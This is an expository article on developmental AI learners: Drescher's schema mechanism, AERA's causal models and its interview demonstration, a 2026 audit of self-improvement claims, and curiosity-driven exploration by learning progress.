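Suppose the program takes 9,000 steps, each starting with nothing touching the hand's left side. It moves its hand left in 900 of them and does something else in the other 8,100. (These counts are invented.) The left-touch item turns on after 45 of the left moves and 81 of the other actions. The probabilities are 45/900 = 0.05 and 81/8,100 = 0.01, so the ratio is 5. The program creates the schema "no context/move hand left/touch on left".

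This schema works only 5% of the time, so the program searches for a context. For every item, it compares the schema's success rate when the item is on beforehand with its rate when the item is off. Suppose the hand began in the far right-hand corner of its range for 100 of the 900 left moves, and 25 of those led to a touch, compared with 20 of the 800 moves that began elsewhere. The success rates are 0.25 and 0.025, a ratio of 10, so the program creates a second schema with "hand in far right-hand corner" as its context. It keeps the original, and the new schema can acquire further context items in the same way.

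To save memory, the program keeps a small counter for each pairing of a schema and an item instead of full totals. It alternates between trials with and without the action, adding 2 when the result occurs with the action and subtracting 3 when it occurs without it. When the counter reaches 15, the program creates the new schema. If the result has probability p with the action and q without it, the counter changes on average by 2p − 3q per pair of trials, so it tends to rise only when p is more than one and a half times q. In the example, it rises by 0.07 per pair and would need roughly 200 pairs to reach 15. Marginal attribution can therefore find rare results, but it needs a lot of experience.

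Some refinements make the statistics less misleading. If a reliable schema already predicted that moving the hand forward would cause a touch, that touch does not count against moving left. Once a schema has a more specific version, the program leaves the trials that version covers out of the original schema's statistics and looks for other conditions. When several items qualify as context at once, the program picks the one that is on least often.

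The method considers context items one at a time, which avoids searching 10⁶⁷ contexts but misses some combinations of items that matter only together. For example, a button might work only when exactly one of two switches is on, with each switch on half the time. Neither switch alone changes the odds that the button works, so both ratios stay at 1 and the program never adds either switch to the context.

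### Objects out of sight

The schema for moving left from the corner still fails three times out of four. Success depends on whether the object is in a particular square, and no item shows that when the eye is looking elsewhere. But the successes come in runs because the object rarely moves. If it has one chance in 200 of moving at each step, it will still be in the same square 20 steps later about 90% of the time.

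The program therefore records how often each schema succeeds given that it succeeded the last time. When this rate is high but the schema's overall reliability is low, the program creates a synthetic item, an on/off item that means "this schema would succeed if tried now". Other schemas can then use the synthetic item in their contexts and results, just as they use the original 141 items.

No sensor supplies the item's value, so the program has to work it out. Trying the schema shows whether the item should be on or off. Otherwise, the program can rely on other reliable schemas, such as a more specific version of the original whose context currently holds. Without such evidence, it leaves the item on or off for as long as that state has lasted on average, then marks it unknown. The item therefore stays on for a while after the program touches the object, even if it moves its hand away and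 looks somewhere else.

This is a modest kind of object permanence. The item represents only an expected touch on one side of the hand after one particular movement, not a thing that can also be seen and carried. The program gets closer to representing such a thing when it can refer to places regardless of how the hand reached them.

### Reaching a result as an action

A composite action is defined by the result it brings about. In the book's version, the program creates one whenever a result first appears in a schema. To carry it out, the program looks for a chain of schemas leading from the current situation to that result, in which each schema's result provides the context for the next. Getting the hand to the middle square may take one movement or two, in different directions, but the program treats it as the same action each time.

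The mechanism gives each composite action its own bare schema, so it can use marginal attribution again to learn, for example, what follows from having the hand in the middle square. A synthetic item based on such a schema represents the presence of something to touch beside that square, however the hand gets there.

Longer chains are more likely to fail because every schema in them must work. Five schemas that each work 95% of the time will all succeed in about 77% of attempts, or about 59% if each works 90% of the time. Each schema's result must also match the next schema's whole context, which may contain several items. The program cannot keep statistics on every combination of results, so it tracks only combinations that already form the context of a reliable schema.

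### What the program learned

In Drescher's run, the program's first schema was that closing the hand makes it closed. The program then learned how the hand moves between neighbouring squares. It also learned 55 of the 80 schemas for how a gaze movement shifts an object from one square of the window to another. It learned which visual details distinguish the hand from other objects, and what the hand feels and tastes like when it is in front of the body.

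With composite actions, the program could move its hand to touch something it saw, or shift its gaze to see something it was touching. Its synthetic items came to map where there was something to touch and where there was something to see. It then connected the maps, so that when the item for a touchable object at some place was on, it could predict that looking there would show the object. It could likewise predict from seeing an object that reaching there would touch it. Other synthetic items used texture or visual details to record which object was where.

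Corbacho (2019), in *Towards Self-constructive Artificial Intelligence*, says the program replicated several early milestones in an infant's concept of a persistent object, and Ramstad found that it learned in an order close to the one Piaget described. This is weak evidence about infants because the program builds its later structures from its earlier ones, so some of that order was unavoidable.

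Drescher ran the program on a Connection Machine, a parallel supercomputer, with more than 4,000 processors, and a run took about a day. The program never deletes a schema, even after better ones have replaced it. Runs ended when memory was full, at roughly 3,600 schemas for the thesis and 7,400 for the book, so nobody knows how much more it would have learned with more memory.

Ramstad wanted to know whether the results came from Drescher's published ideas or from undocumented details of the code. The new version needed about two and a half days of processor time for 10,000 steps and had room for 3,600 schemas. Only two of the twenty runs reached 10,000 steps before running out of space. On average, the runs produced 41 of the gaze-shift schemas, compared with 55 for Drescher's program, which had room for twice as many schemas. In nine runs, the program also learned that closing the hand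 works most reliably if the hand is open first. The simulated hand opens by itself after three steps, so closing a hand that is already closed sometimes leaves it open.

This is good evidence that marginal attribution works in this world. It does not confirm the results about persistent objects, which rest on Drescher's own runs, because Ramstad left out working composite actions and didn't analyse the synthetic items. Ramstad also points out that neither the thesis nor the book measured how well the program could use its knowledge to reach goals.

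### Cheaper and more accurate versions

The program keeps a counter for each of 141 items in each of its 3,600 schemas, or about half a million counters. Foner and Maes (1994) point out in *Paying Attention to What's Important* that the work of relating actions to sensor changes grows with the square of the problem's size. They propose a focus of attention, which limits both the sensor items the program considers at each step and the schemas it updates. Versions of the schema mechanism with these limits learned the same knowledge with far less computation and only slightly more experience.

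Holmes and Isbell, who were more concerned with accuracy, found that Drescher's ratio missed many true effects in worlds whose structure they knew. For instance, if two actions produce the same result equally often, the ratio may not reveal either effect. Their program creates a schema for any result that has followed an action often enough, then uses the context search to find when that result occurs.

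They also changed the synthetic items. Drescher's program creates one only if a schema's successes come in runs, which suits objects that stay put. Theirs creates one for any schema that is still unreliable when the context search can't improve it further. It then learns which actions turn the item on or off, instead of assuming that the item will keep its value for an average length of time.

Holmes and Isbell compared the two sets of rules in three tiny worlds with hidden states. The table gives the share of wrong predictions over ten runs of 10,000 steps.

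| Learner | Flip | Float/reset | Modified float/reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drescher's rules, no synthetic items | 39.9% | 13.9% | 31.5% |
| Drescher's rules, with synthetic items | 42.6% | 14.0% | 29.9% |
| Holmes and Isbell's rules, no synthetic items | 33.1% | 13.6% | 12.8% |
| Holmes and Isbell's rules, with synthetic items | 2.0% | 13.6% | 0.7% |

In flip, Drescher's synthetic items made the predictions worse, because the hidden state changes quickly and the program keeps old values for too long. In the original float/reset world, the hidden state changes partly by chance, and none of the learners gains much from tracking it.

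It's less clear that the new rules would suit Drescher's own world, because they create schemas more freely and his program was already running out of memory. When Holmes and Isbell moved on to recordings of Japanese vowels, with twelve sensors of five values each, they had to delete weak schemas, limit contexts to two or three items and switch off the synthetic items. With the three-item limit, the program's error rate while learning was still only 1.2%, compared with 30.3% for a predictor that assumed nothing would change.

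Other successors kept the idea of building on earlier schemas but changed how the system stores them. Johnston describes Chaput's Constructivist Learning Architecture of 2004, which uses self-organising maps. These are neural networks in which neighbouring units come to respond to similar inputs. Units in one map stand for features that tend to occur together, and higher maps combine the units of lower ones. The system uses its highest-level schemas when it can and falls back on simpler ones when those aren't available. People do something similar when a familiar routine breaks down, and Chaput took the principle from research on infants.

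Perotto and Alvares arranged schemas in trees, with general situations at the root and special cases towards the leaves. A later version, CALM, added synthetic elements to represent hidden properties. Composite actions closely resemble "options" in reinforcement learning. An option consists of a policy, the situations in which it can start, and a condition for stopping. Both let a learner treat a long series of movements as one choice.

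### Does constructivism say how to construct?

Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, object that constructivism treats knowledge as something learners build but never specifies the operations they use to build it. AI systems inspired by constructivism can therefore accumulate representations, with no guarantee that they can recombine them or add new ones without damaging the old. Their examples of constructivist AI include curriculum learning, which trains a model on progressively harder data, and transfer learning, which reuses knowledge from one task in another.

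This complaint doesn't apply to Drescher's program, though it is reasonable about assimilation and accommodation, which don't specify when to change a schema or what to change it into. Marginal attribution has exact conditions for creating a schema and for adding to its context, and the program has further rules for creating synthetic items and composite actions. Ramstad could build a working copy of most of it from the thesis and the book, with some help from Drescher on missing details.

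Eponon and colleagues propose an alternative framework, ReSynth, but it is less specific. Its decomposition operator δ takes something observed and returns the constraints that govern it. Its recomposition operator ρ returns every arrangement that satisfies those constraints, including ones nobody has seen. They leave the full formal version for later work, and their definition of δ gives its inputs and outputs but no procedure for finding the constraints. Finding them is the hard part, and marginal attribution, despite its limits, is a procedure for doing something similar.

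Their complaint about recombination is harder to answer. They want the ability to represent "John loves Mary" to bring with it the ability to represent "Mary loves John". Drescher's program can chain its schemas in new orders, and adding a schema does not erase an old one. But its schemas contain no variables. The 80 gaze-shift schemas are all instances of one rule, that moving the eye one square shifts the picture one square the other way. A person who had worked out 55 of them would know the other 25, but the program has to learn each one separately. For a window of 50 squares by 50, it would need 9,800 such schemas, more than its memory could hold.

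## How AERA grows causal models from a small seed

The units that AERA learns contain variables, so it can express a rule such as "new position = old position + distance moved" with only two models. Its models also handle quantities and clock times, and it deletes models that keep failing. Eric Nivel and Thórisson designed AERA with researchers in several European countries, and the European Union funded the work from 2009 to 2012. It is probably the most developed system built expressly to grow from a seed.

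AERA originally stood for Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. "Autocatalytic" means that the system's parts create further parts, "endogenous" that its behaviour comes from its own goals rather than from an operator, and "reflective" that it can inspect its own workings. Its programming language, Replicode, suits this design. According to OpenAERA, Replicode is for short programs that run in parallel, respond to patterns in the data, and can produce new code as they run.

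### Facts and two-sided models

AERA stores what it observes as facts. Each fact has content, a likelihood between 0 and 1, and a time interval during which AERA treats the content as true. For example, "Hand at position 10, likelihood 1, from 0 to 0.2 seconds" is a fact. A counter-fact records that AERA did not observe something during an interval. Predictions and goals have the same form. A prediction gives a state that AERA expects during a future interval, and a goal gives a state that AERA aims to reach.

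A model connects a left pattern and a right pattern, with variables in place of particular values. It also has guards, which are equations for calculating the values on one side from those on the other. For a hand that slides along a rail, a model could have "move hand by d" on the left and "hand at p" on the right. Its guard would be p = q + d, where q is the hand's position before the move.

AERA can run this model in both directions. If the hand is at 10 and the command is to move it by 5, AERA runs the model forwards and predicts that the hand will be at 15. If the goal is to have the hand at 22, AERA runs the model backwards, works out that d = 22 − 10, and adopts the subgoal "move hand by 12", which it can carry out directly. It can also reason backwards from an observation. When it sees the hand in a new position, it may assume that a command moved it. Because AERA uses the same model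 to predict and to act, any correction to the model improves both.

Models form a hierarchy by connecting wherever the output of one matches a pattern in another. Predictions pass up from the sensors, while subgoals pass down from the drives to the commands. A drive such as "keep operating successfully" doesn't match any possible sensor reading, so designers also write a few top-level models that tie each drive to something observable, as S1's designers did with the words "thank you".

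### Learning from a surprise

AERA builds new models only after a goal succeeds without any model having predicted it, or after a prediction fails. Whenever AERA creates a goal or a prediction, it also creates a small program, called a pattern extractor, to explain such an outcome if it happens.

Suppose AERA controls the hand on the rail but has no model of what its commands do. (S1 never had to learn this, because its seed already contained models of its commands.) The hand is at 10, and AERA's goal is to have it at 15 within one second. Its designers make it issue the command "move hand by 5", and the hand reaches 15. Nivel and colleagues tried this kind of "motor babbling" in a prototype, using manually written goals, but did not allow it in S1. After the move, the extractor works as follows.

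1. It has been collecting inputs since AERA created the goal. They are a reading of 10 from the hand, a lamp that flickered during that reading, a door slamming, and the motor's report that it carried out the command.
2. At the goal's deadline, it checks whether any model predicted the success. None did, so it continues.
3. It discards inputs that have already triggered a model or that AERA has already combined into a larger pattern. If AERA has a model in which a slamming door leads to a draught, the slam goes.
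4. It puts the remaining inputs in order of time and builds candidate models from them, with an earlier input on the left and the hand's arrival on the right. Its only guide to causes is the heuristic "time precedence indicates causality". Inputs that overlap in time go on the left together, so the flicker and the reading of 10 make one candidate, and the command makes another.
5. It replaces particular values with variables and looks for guards in a short list of linear formulas. The command had d = 5 and the hand ended at p = 15, which fits both p = 3d and p = d + 10. If q is the starting position, p = q + d fits too.
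6. The starting position appears on neither side of the command model. To use it, the extractor goes back to an older input, the reading of 10, and builds a second model from it. This second model is a precondition. It predicts that the first model will work when the hand is at q, and it supplies the value of q.
7. It deletes any candidate that sets no deadline for its prediction, since AERA could never check such a model.

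One event can't show which formula is right, so suppose AERA has a candidate model for each. When it next moves the hand by 4, starting from 15, the three models predict 12, 14 and 19. The hand arrives at 19, which rules out every formula except p = q + d. The model that attributes the movement to the flickering lamp fails the next time the lamp flickers and the hand stays where it is.

Drescher's program collects statistics before it creates a schema, whereas AERA guesses a model after a single event and collects the statistics afterwards. This is much faster when the guess is good, but it also produces many bad models, some of which will do well by luck. If AERA had 1,000 worthless models, each with a 50% chance of getting any prediction right, about one would get its first ten predictions right. AERA never stops testing its models, so the lucky ones eventually make wrong predictions.

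More testing of the same kind doesn't help when two events have a common cause. Suppose the workshop robot's charging plate hums just before the battery gauge starts to rise, because the same current produces both. The hum predicts charging perfectly, so a model with "hum" on the left will earn a high rating, even though playing a recording of the hum wouldn't charge the battery. AERA can discover the mistake only by producing a hum itself or hearing one from another source. Its models are therefore meant to capture causes, but sometimes capture only correlations. Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that AERA has difficulty with hidden causes, and that it lacks the curiosity to form a hypothesis and run an experiment.

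### Learning when a model applies

A model made entirely of variables applies to anything that fits its pattern, so it may be right in some cases and wrong in others. AERA narrows the model by adding preconditions based on its past successes and failures. In an example from Nivel and colleagues, a system has the goal of reaching Reykjavik University and starts with the model that any bus goes there, whatever its colour, line number and licence plate. It then observes four yellow buses, of which the two on line 19 reach the university and the two on lines 14 and 15 do not.

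After the first success, AERA stores that exact bus, including its plate, as a case in which the model works. The second bus differs only in its plate, so AERA adds a more general precondition that accepts any yellow bus on line 19. From the two failures, AERA similarly forms a general precondition for failure that covers any yellow bus on any line. That would rule out line 19 as well, so AERA adds another model that blocks the failure precondition for line 19. The narrow cases compete with the general ones, and AERA drops whichever perform badly or are no longer used.

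At the end of this, AERA still treats yellow as relevant because every bus it saw was yellow. It has to wait for a red bus on line 19 to come past, whereas a curious learner would look for one.

### Rating and removing models

AERA rates each model by its reliability:

Reliability = e⁺ / (e + 1)

Here e is the number of the model's predictions that AERA has checked, and e⁺ is the number that came true. The extra 1 keeps new models from ranking too high. A model with 1 success in 1 prediction scores 0.5, one with 9 in 10 scores 0.82, and one with 90 in 100 scores 0.89. A new model therefore has little influence until it has a record of correct predictions, so AERA can add models freely without disrupting behaviour that already works.

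When a model's reliability falls below a threshold, AERA phases it out. AERA keeps checking the model's predictions but stops using them for anything else. If the model's reliability recovers, AERA brings it back. If it falls below a second, lower threshold, AERA deletes the model. A separate routine can remove models that AERA hasn't used for a long time.

With this formula alone, AERA would be slow to phase out a model with a long record when the environment suddenly changes. If the first threshold is 0.5, a model with 90 successes in 100 would have to fail 80 times in a row. Nivel and colleagues therefore base the decision on a smaller, fixed number of observations. If the model's record is scaled down to 9 successes in 10, only 8 failures are needed.

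### Choosing what to compute

Every match between an input and a model creates a job, which is a request to process that input with that model. AERA can rarely finish all its jobs in time, so it ranks them and keeps revising the ranking. The calculation starts from urgency:

Urgency(x) = 1 − h(x) / (h_max + U)

The input x can be a fact, a prediction or a goal. The time left before it expires is h(x), the longest time left for any input is h_max, and U is a positive constant. Three more formulas lead to the priorities:

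Expected value(x) = Urgency(x) × Likelihood(x)

Priority of predicting from x = Utility of the model for current goals × Expected value(x)

Priority of deriving a subgoal from x = Utility of the model for current predictions × Expected value(x)

AERA gives a sensor reading a likelihood of 1. It calculates the likelihood of a prediction or a goal by multiplying the reliabilities of all the models in the chain that led to it, so the results of long chains get less attention. It also lowers the value of a goal if it predicts that the desired state will occur anyway. A model's utility for goals is the highest expected value among the unmet goals it has produced, divided by the highest such value for any model. AERA calculates utility for predictions in the same way.

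Suppose the longest time left is 9 seconds, U is 1, and a sensor reading expires in 2 seconds. The reading's urgency is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, and its expected value is also 0.8. Two models match it. The first has produced the most valuable unmet goal in the system, so its utility is 1 and its job has a priority of 0.8. The second model's best goal is worth a quarter as much, so its job has a priority of 0.2. AERA runs the first model first and may never get to the second. AERA's goals therefore determine which predictions it makes, which in turn determine which goals it works on.

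The published formulas mistakenly give a goal whose deadline has passed the maximum urgency, 1. Nivel and colleagues write in the text that its urgency falls to zero. The program presumably works as the text describes, since otherwise it would put missed goals first.

Building new models also takes time, and AERA gives it higher priority when there is something to explain. For predictions, the incentive grows as the success rate for that kind of prediction falls below its earlier best. This resembles a simple version of what later researchers call learning progress. Before committing to a subgoal, AERA uses the time available to simulate the consequences. It drops the subgoal if pursuing it would interfere with a more valuable goal, or if AERA has a better way to achieve the same result.

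Each time a model makes a prediction, AERA records that it did so and treats the record as another input. It can therefore build models about its own models, such as the preconditions above. AERA also measures how often it misses deadlines and cancels jobs. When overloaded, it could ignore unlikely predictions or phase out more models. It could also find sequences of models that it runs routinely and compile them into machine code, which would be faster but less flexible.

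Nivel and colleagues call this bounded recursive self-improvement, and the bounds are tighter than the phrase suggests. AERA can change its models and adjust some thresholds, but it can't change its protected drives, its list of formulas for guards, or its procedures for chaining models, checking predictions and extracting patterns. By Yudkowsky's distinction, this is mostly weak self-improvement.

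### Learning to conduct an interview

Before taking over each role, S1 watched two people talk in a simulated video call. They saw each other as animated figures, with a table of objects between them. Motion sensors tracked their heads and arms, and microphones recorded their speech. Both were developers of S1, and they improvised.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Three cubes and two spheres, in red and blue | Can, glass bottle, plastic bottle, cardboard box, newspaper, wooden cube |
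| Task | The interviewer asks for objects to be moved | The interviewer asks about materials and recycling |
| Speech | Short commands; the interviewee is silent | A vocabulary of 100 words, with no grammar supplied |
| Observation | About 2.5 minutes, 17 turns | About 20 hours, 8,000 turns |
| Errors reported afterwards | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, S1 learned that it could move an object by grabbing it and then moving the hand that held it. As interviewer, it learned that it could also have an object moved by asking the other person to move it. It connected "there" with a pointing gesture, and took "it" to mean the object most relevant to its current goals, usually the one somebody had just picked up.

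In the second, S1 learned to build sentences in the right word order, to hold up or look at an object while talking about it, and to take turns without long pauses. S1 had also seen the interviewer interrupt when an interview was about to run over its time limit. The developer playing the interviewee deliberately gave long answers to the first questions, which S1 had never seen anyone do. S1 predicted that it would miss the deadline and interrupted. A program that only replayed common sequences would probably not have done this, so the interruption is good evidence that S1 was using predictions to pursue a goal.

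Nivel and colleagues checked the videos for errors and ran a statistical analysis to find sequences of events that recur with similar timing. The most common sequence was a question followed by an answer, with similar timing whether or not S1 took part. One pattern of 49 events appeared in all three conditions (two people, S1 as interviewer, S1 as interviewee) and covered 77% of the total time. Conversations between two people contained somewhat more complex patterns. Nivel and colleagues conclude that S1 had "without doubt" mastered the communication it observed.

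### What S1 started with and what its developers did not test

S1 received the filtered words from its speech recogniser and the position and rotation of labelled body parts from the motion sensors, so it did not have to locate hands in images. For the second experiment, the seed also contained models that rewarded the interviewee for speaking and the interviewer for getting the interviewee to speak. The developers did not write rules by hand for the order and timing of events, or for which words and gestures went with which objects and goals. S1 had to learn these, which was still a substantial task.

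It's much harder to tell how far S1 could generalize beyond the conversations it had watched. Nivel and colleagues list fifteen examples of the sentence patterns people used, such as "Plastic is made from petroleum." With so few topics, a system that had stored thousands of questions and replies might sound just as competent. To test this, the developers could have removed every instance of one question about one object from the 20 hours of recordings, then asked S1 that question. They could also have given the same recordings to a simpler learner, such as one that copies the reply that most often followed a similar question.

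The human partner in the tests was one of the two developers S1 had learned from. Nivel and colleagues argue that S1's skills should carry over to other people because the developers weren't trained actors. This argument is weak because both developers, unlike a stranger, knew which words and gestures the system could handle. They also don't report repeating the 20 hours of learning with a fresh copy of S1, or having outsiders judge the videos without knowing which participant was the machine.

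The test recordings lasted tens of minutes each and contained no errors. At the pace of the learning sessions, half an hour contains about 200 turns, and 200 turns without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, which would still be very good. The narrowness of the test is a bigger problem than its length.

### When the rules of a task change

A system that learns throughout its life should cope when its world changes, and should not have to start again if the world changes back. Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues (2021) tested learners for both abilities in *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format of the Cart-Pole Task*. In the cart-pole task, a learner pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole balanced on it. The learners practised the original task (phase A1), then a changed version (phase B), then the original again (phase A2).

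Most of the learners never did as well in phase B as they had in A1, and some fell far short. While retraining, they also lost what they had learned in A1, so their performance dropped even further when the original task returned in A2. Eberding and colleagues found that only NARS, a reasoning system by Pei Wang, did about as well in A2 as in A1.

The result supports NARS rather than AERA, but the two have much in common. Both treat knowledge as uncertain and open to revision, rate it by experience, and are designed to work without ever having enough time or information. Nivel and colleagues considered NARS the closest existing work to theirs. In 2013, NARS could draw more kinds of inference, such as analogies, while AERA handled time better. The success of NARS makes it more plausible that a system of this type can avoid forgetting, but it doesn't show that AERA's particular mechanisms do.

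Phasing out ought to help AERA with such a task. When the rules changed, its old models would start to fail, and AERA would silence them without deleting them. If the old rules soon returned, the models' predictions would come true again and AERA would bring them back. But in a long phase B, the old models would keep failing until they fell below the second threshold, and AERA would delete them. Preconditions could prevent this if something observable, such as the colour of the cart, showed which rules applied. Without such a sign, AERA's memory of the first task would depend on how long the second one lasted and where its designers had set the threshold.

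The group's later research addresses some of S1's other gaps. Thórisson's *Selected Publications & Presentations* lists papers on transferring knowledge between tasks (2020), analogy (2022), systems that explain themselves (2023), and using analogy to generalise causal knowledge (2024). Analogy matters because S1 could recognise two things as similar only if they fitted the same pattern. The newest scientific papers on the list date from 2024. The interview remains the project's best-known demonstration.

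### The 2026 audit of self-improvement claims

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined the evidence in 114 studies of self-improving AI, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. The 2013 report on S1 is the oldest of them. The audit separates claims about a finished system from claims about the process that improved it. The claim that AERA improves itself recursively is about the process, so it needs different evidence from the claim that S1 can conduct an interview.

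Chen and colleagues grade the evidence from E0 to E4. The last column shows how many of the 90 studies received each grade.

| Grade | What the study reports | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A demonstration, with no quantitative evaluation of the change | 2 |
| E1 | A measured gain, but only on tasks used in development | 7 |
| E2 | A test at least partly on tasks kept out of development | 36 |
| E3 | E2, plus tests across rounds of improvement or in repeated runs of the whole process | 32 |
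| E4 | E3, plus a comparison involving the improvement procedure at an equal budget | 13 |

The 2013 report gets an E0. According to the audit, it has no repeated runs, no tests between rounds of learning, no comparison with another method at an equal budget, and no null control. A null control runs the same process with useless feedback or useless changes to see how much apparent progress comes from luck. Chen and colleagues calculate that a process that tries 99 worthless changes and keeps each one that gets the best noisy score so far will accept about four of them. An equivalent check for AERA would shuffle the order of events in the recordings and count the "reliable" models AERA still found.

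The grade may be too harsh. Nivel and colleagues counted errors and turns and published timing statistics, but only for S1 after it had learned. Nobody measured how much it had improved, which is presumably why the audit counts the work as a demonstration. A more generous reader might argue for an E2, treating the live interviews as partly new tasks because people never repeated themselves exactly. An AI assistant also proposed the audit's codes, and people individually checked only some of them, not including those for the 2013 report. In the random sample that people checked, the assistant's codes agreed with the final ones 81% of the time. The study would still lack controls whatever its grade, and a low grade means that a study reports little evidence, not that its system failed.

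Even a long record of rising scores would not prove that the improvement procedure had become better. Chen and colleagues imagine two states of a system, A and B, that both score zero on a test. Any improvement procedure adds 0.1 to the score in state A and 0.8 in state B. If researchers observe an early procedure in A and a later one in B, the later one looks far better, although the two are equally good. To compare them fairly, researchers have to run both from the same starting state with the same budget. Only 4 of the 26 studies that claim a better improvement procedure do this. One of the four tested MetaRSI, whose revised procedure added 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the original. Such results are hard to reconcile with the statement on OpenAERA's undated page that AERA is the only implemented system for achieving bounded recursive self-improvement.

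A strict version of this comparison would be difficult with AERA, because the same models hold its knowledge and guide its further learning. Researchers could still use the two interview experiments to test whether early learning speeds up later learning, which is the central promise of bootstrapping. One copy of S1 could have started the second experiment with the models it had learned in the first, and another with only the seed. Nivel and colleagues report a single figure, about 20 hours, so we can't tell whether the experienced copy would have needed less time.

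## How a learner chooses what to practise and where new tasks come from

AERA learned about buses from whichever ones came past, and could not go looking for a red one. A system that starts from a small seed has a greater need to seek out what to learn from, because it knows almost nothing and most of its possible actions will teach it very little. The workshop robot's only drive, to keep its battery above half, helps little with this. It gives the robot a reason to find the charging plate, but once the robot can reach the plate reliably, it has no reason to find out which boxes slide or what is behind the door.

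People could write a series of lessons for the robot, each with its own reward. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, object that a robot that learns all its life would need thousands of these. People also often misjudge which version of a task a machine will find easier. They propose intrinsic motivation instead, which is reward that the learner generates for itself. Designers can add it to any reward from outside:

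r = rᵉ + βrⁱ

Here rᵉ is the outside reward, rⁱ is the intrinsic reward, and β sets how much rⁱ counts. The hard part is choosing rⁱ.

### Why surprise is a poor guide

One natural choice for rⁱ is prediction error. If the robot can't predict what a box will do, it has something to learn about boxes, so it should push more of them. This works as long as the robot could eventually predict everything it meets. If someone leaves a television showing static in the workshop, the robot will always predict the next picture wrongly, so it will keep earning reward and may never leave. Rewarding novelty fails in the same way, since the screen never shows exactly the same picture twice.

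Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, describe a version in which the agent holds the remote control and can produce noise by pressing a button. Events that aren't random can cause the same problem. Oudeyer and colleagues give the example of a robot that runs fast into a wall. The laws of mechanics determine how it bounces, but the robot would need exact knowledge of its own body and the wall to predict the bounce. If surprise is its reward, it may keep crashing into walls, which teaches it nothing and could break it.

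A learner can't tell from a single wrong prediction whether more data would help. Epistemic uncertainty is the part of its uncertainty that more data would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty is the rest. Many methods try to estimate the two separately and reward only the epistemic part. According to Hou and colleagues, most of these methods need either strong assumptions about the environment or a great deal of data, and until they have that data, noise largely determines what they explore.

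### Learning progress

Learning progress depends on how errors change, not on how large they are:

LP(a) = E_before(a) − E_now(a)

E_now(a) is the learner's average error over its latest tries at activity a, and E_before(a) is its average error over an earlier set of tries at the same activity.

Suppose the robot can practise three activities. It scores each prediction from 0 (perfect) to 1 (useless) and compares its latest 20 tries at each activity with the 20 before. (These figures are invented.)

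| Activity | Earlier error | Latest error | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling across the empty floor | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Pushing a box | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Watching static | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The robot pushes the box if it is rewarded for progress in reducing its prediction error, whereas rewarding the error itself would lead it to watch static. Once its error with the box settles at, say, 0.05, it stops making progress there and switches to another activity. The robot therefore works through its lessons in a sensible order without anyone specifying that order.

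In practice, measured errors fluctuate. If static produced an average error of 0.93 and then 0.87, the robot would record progress of 0.06, possibly more than it would from a real skill that improves slowly. Averaging over a longer period reduces this problem but makes the robot slower to notice real progress.

A bigger weakness is that the formula measures past progress, but choosing what to practise requires predicting future progress. Before the robot can grip anything, stacking boxes scores the same as static, because practice brings no progress on either. The formula therefore can't distinguish an impossible skill from one the robot isn't ready to learn. For this reason, methods of this kind usually include some random practice. Oudeyer and colleagues typically had their robots choose 35% of their actions at random.

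The robot also has to compare errors from the same activity. Some earlier systems, including one by Kaplan and Oudeyer, compared the latest error with other recent errors, whatever the robot had been doing. In the table, turning away from the static to roll across the floor would then count as a fall in error from 0.90 to 0.02. The reward would be 0.88, almost six times what the robot gets for learning about boxes, so it would get the most reward by constantly switching activities.

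A robot that starts with no list of activities has to sort its experience into kinds by itself. Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, a system by Oudeyer and colleagues, starts with all experience in one region. When a region contains too many examples, the system splits it at a value of one sensor or motor setting, chosen to make the outcomes within each part as similar as possible. Each region has its own predictor and record of errors. To measure progress in a region, the system smooths its errors over about 25 predictions and compares the result with the value 15 predictions earlier. The robot sometimes acts at random, but otherwise it takes the action whose region has recently shown the most progress.

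Hou and colleagues do the same job with two neural networks instead of regions. One network predicts the next observation. The other predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The intrinsic reward is

rⁱ = g(o, a) − ε

where ε is the logarithm of the current error and g(o, a) is the expected logarithm of the old error, given observation o and action a. For static, both stay equally high and cancel out. Hou and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the noise, that this reward is at least proportional to the information the model gains, and zero when it gains none. They call this a monotone relationship, but a lower limit is weaker than that, because a large reward could still go with a small gain. In tests with added noise, their agent explored more of a 3D maze than agents using earlier methods, and scored higher on Atari games.

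### A robot on a play mat

Oudeyer and colleagues first tried their system in a simulation much like the example above. A two-wheeled robot shared a room with a toy that reacted to sounds, and had to predict its distance from the toy. Some sounds made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was always about zero. Others made the toy stop, so the distance depended on the robot's wheel speeds and took longer to learn to predict. The rest made the toy move at random.

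After about 250 random actions, the robot concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump. It later switched to sounds that made the toy stop, and it rarely used those that made the toy move at random. Over 100 repeats, the robot learned to predict its distance from the stopped toy about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that always acted at random.

For the better-known experiment, they put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with toys. It could not walk. It could turn its head, bash with a leg, and crouch to bite, and it controlled these movements through five settings (two for the head, two for the bash and one for the depth of the crouch). Three on/off sensors showed whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. After each action, it tried to predict these sensors. In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, its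 behaviour went through these phases:

1. It acted at random and rarely saw a toy.
2. It only moved its head.
3. It bit in all directions.
4. It bashed without looking at any toy in particular.
5. It looked around one of the toys, which kept going in and out of view.
6. It looked at the toy it could bite and often managed to bite it.
7. It looked at the toy it could bash and often managed to set it swinging.

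Nobody had rewarded the robot for biting or bashing. To find out how typical this run was, Oudeyer and colleagues trained a model of the mat on several thousand recorded actions and ran the system 200 times in the model. Every simulated run included a period of frequent successful biting, and 78% included one of frequent successful bashing. In 34% of runs, the robot first looked around, then tried both biting and bashing without a target, and then aimed each action at the right toy. In a few runs the order was quite different, with bashing before biting.

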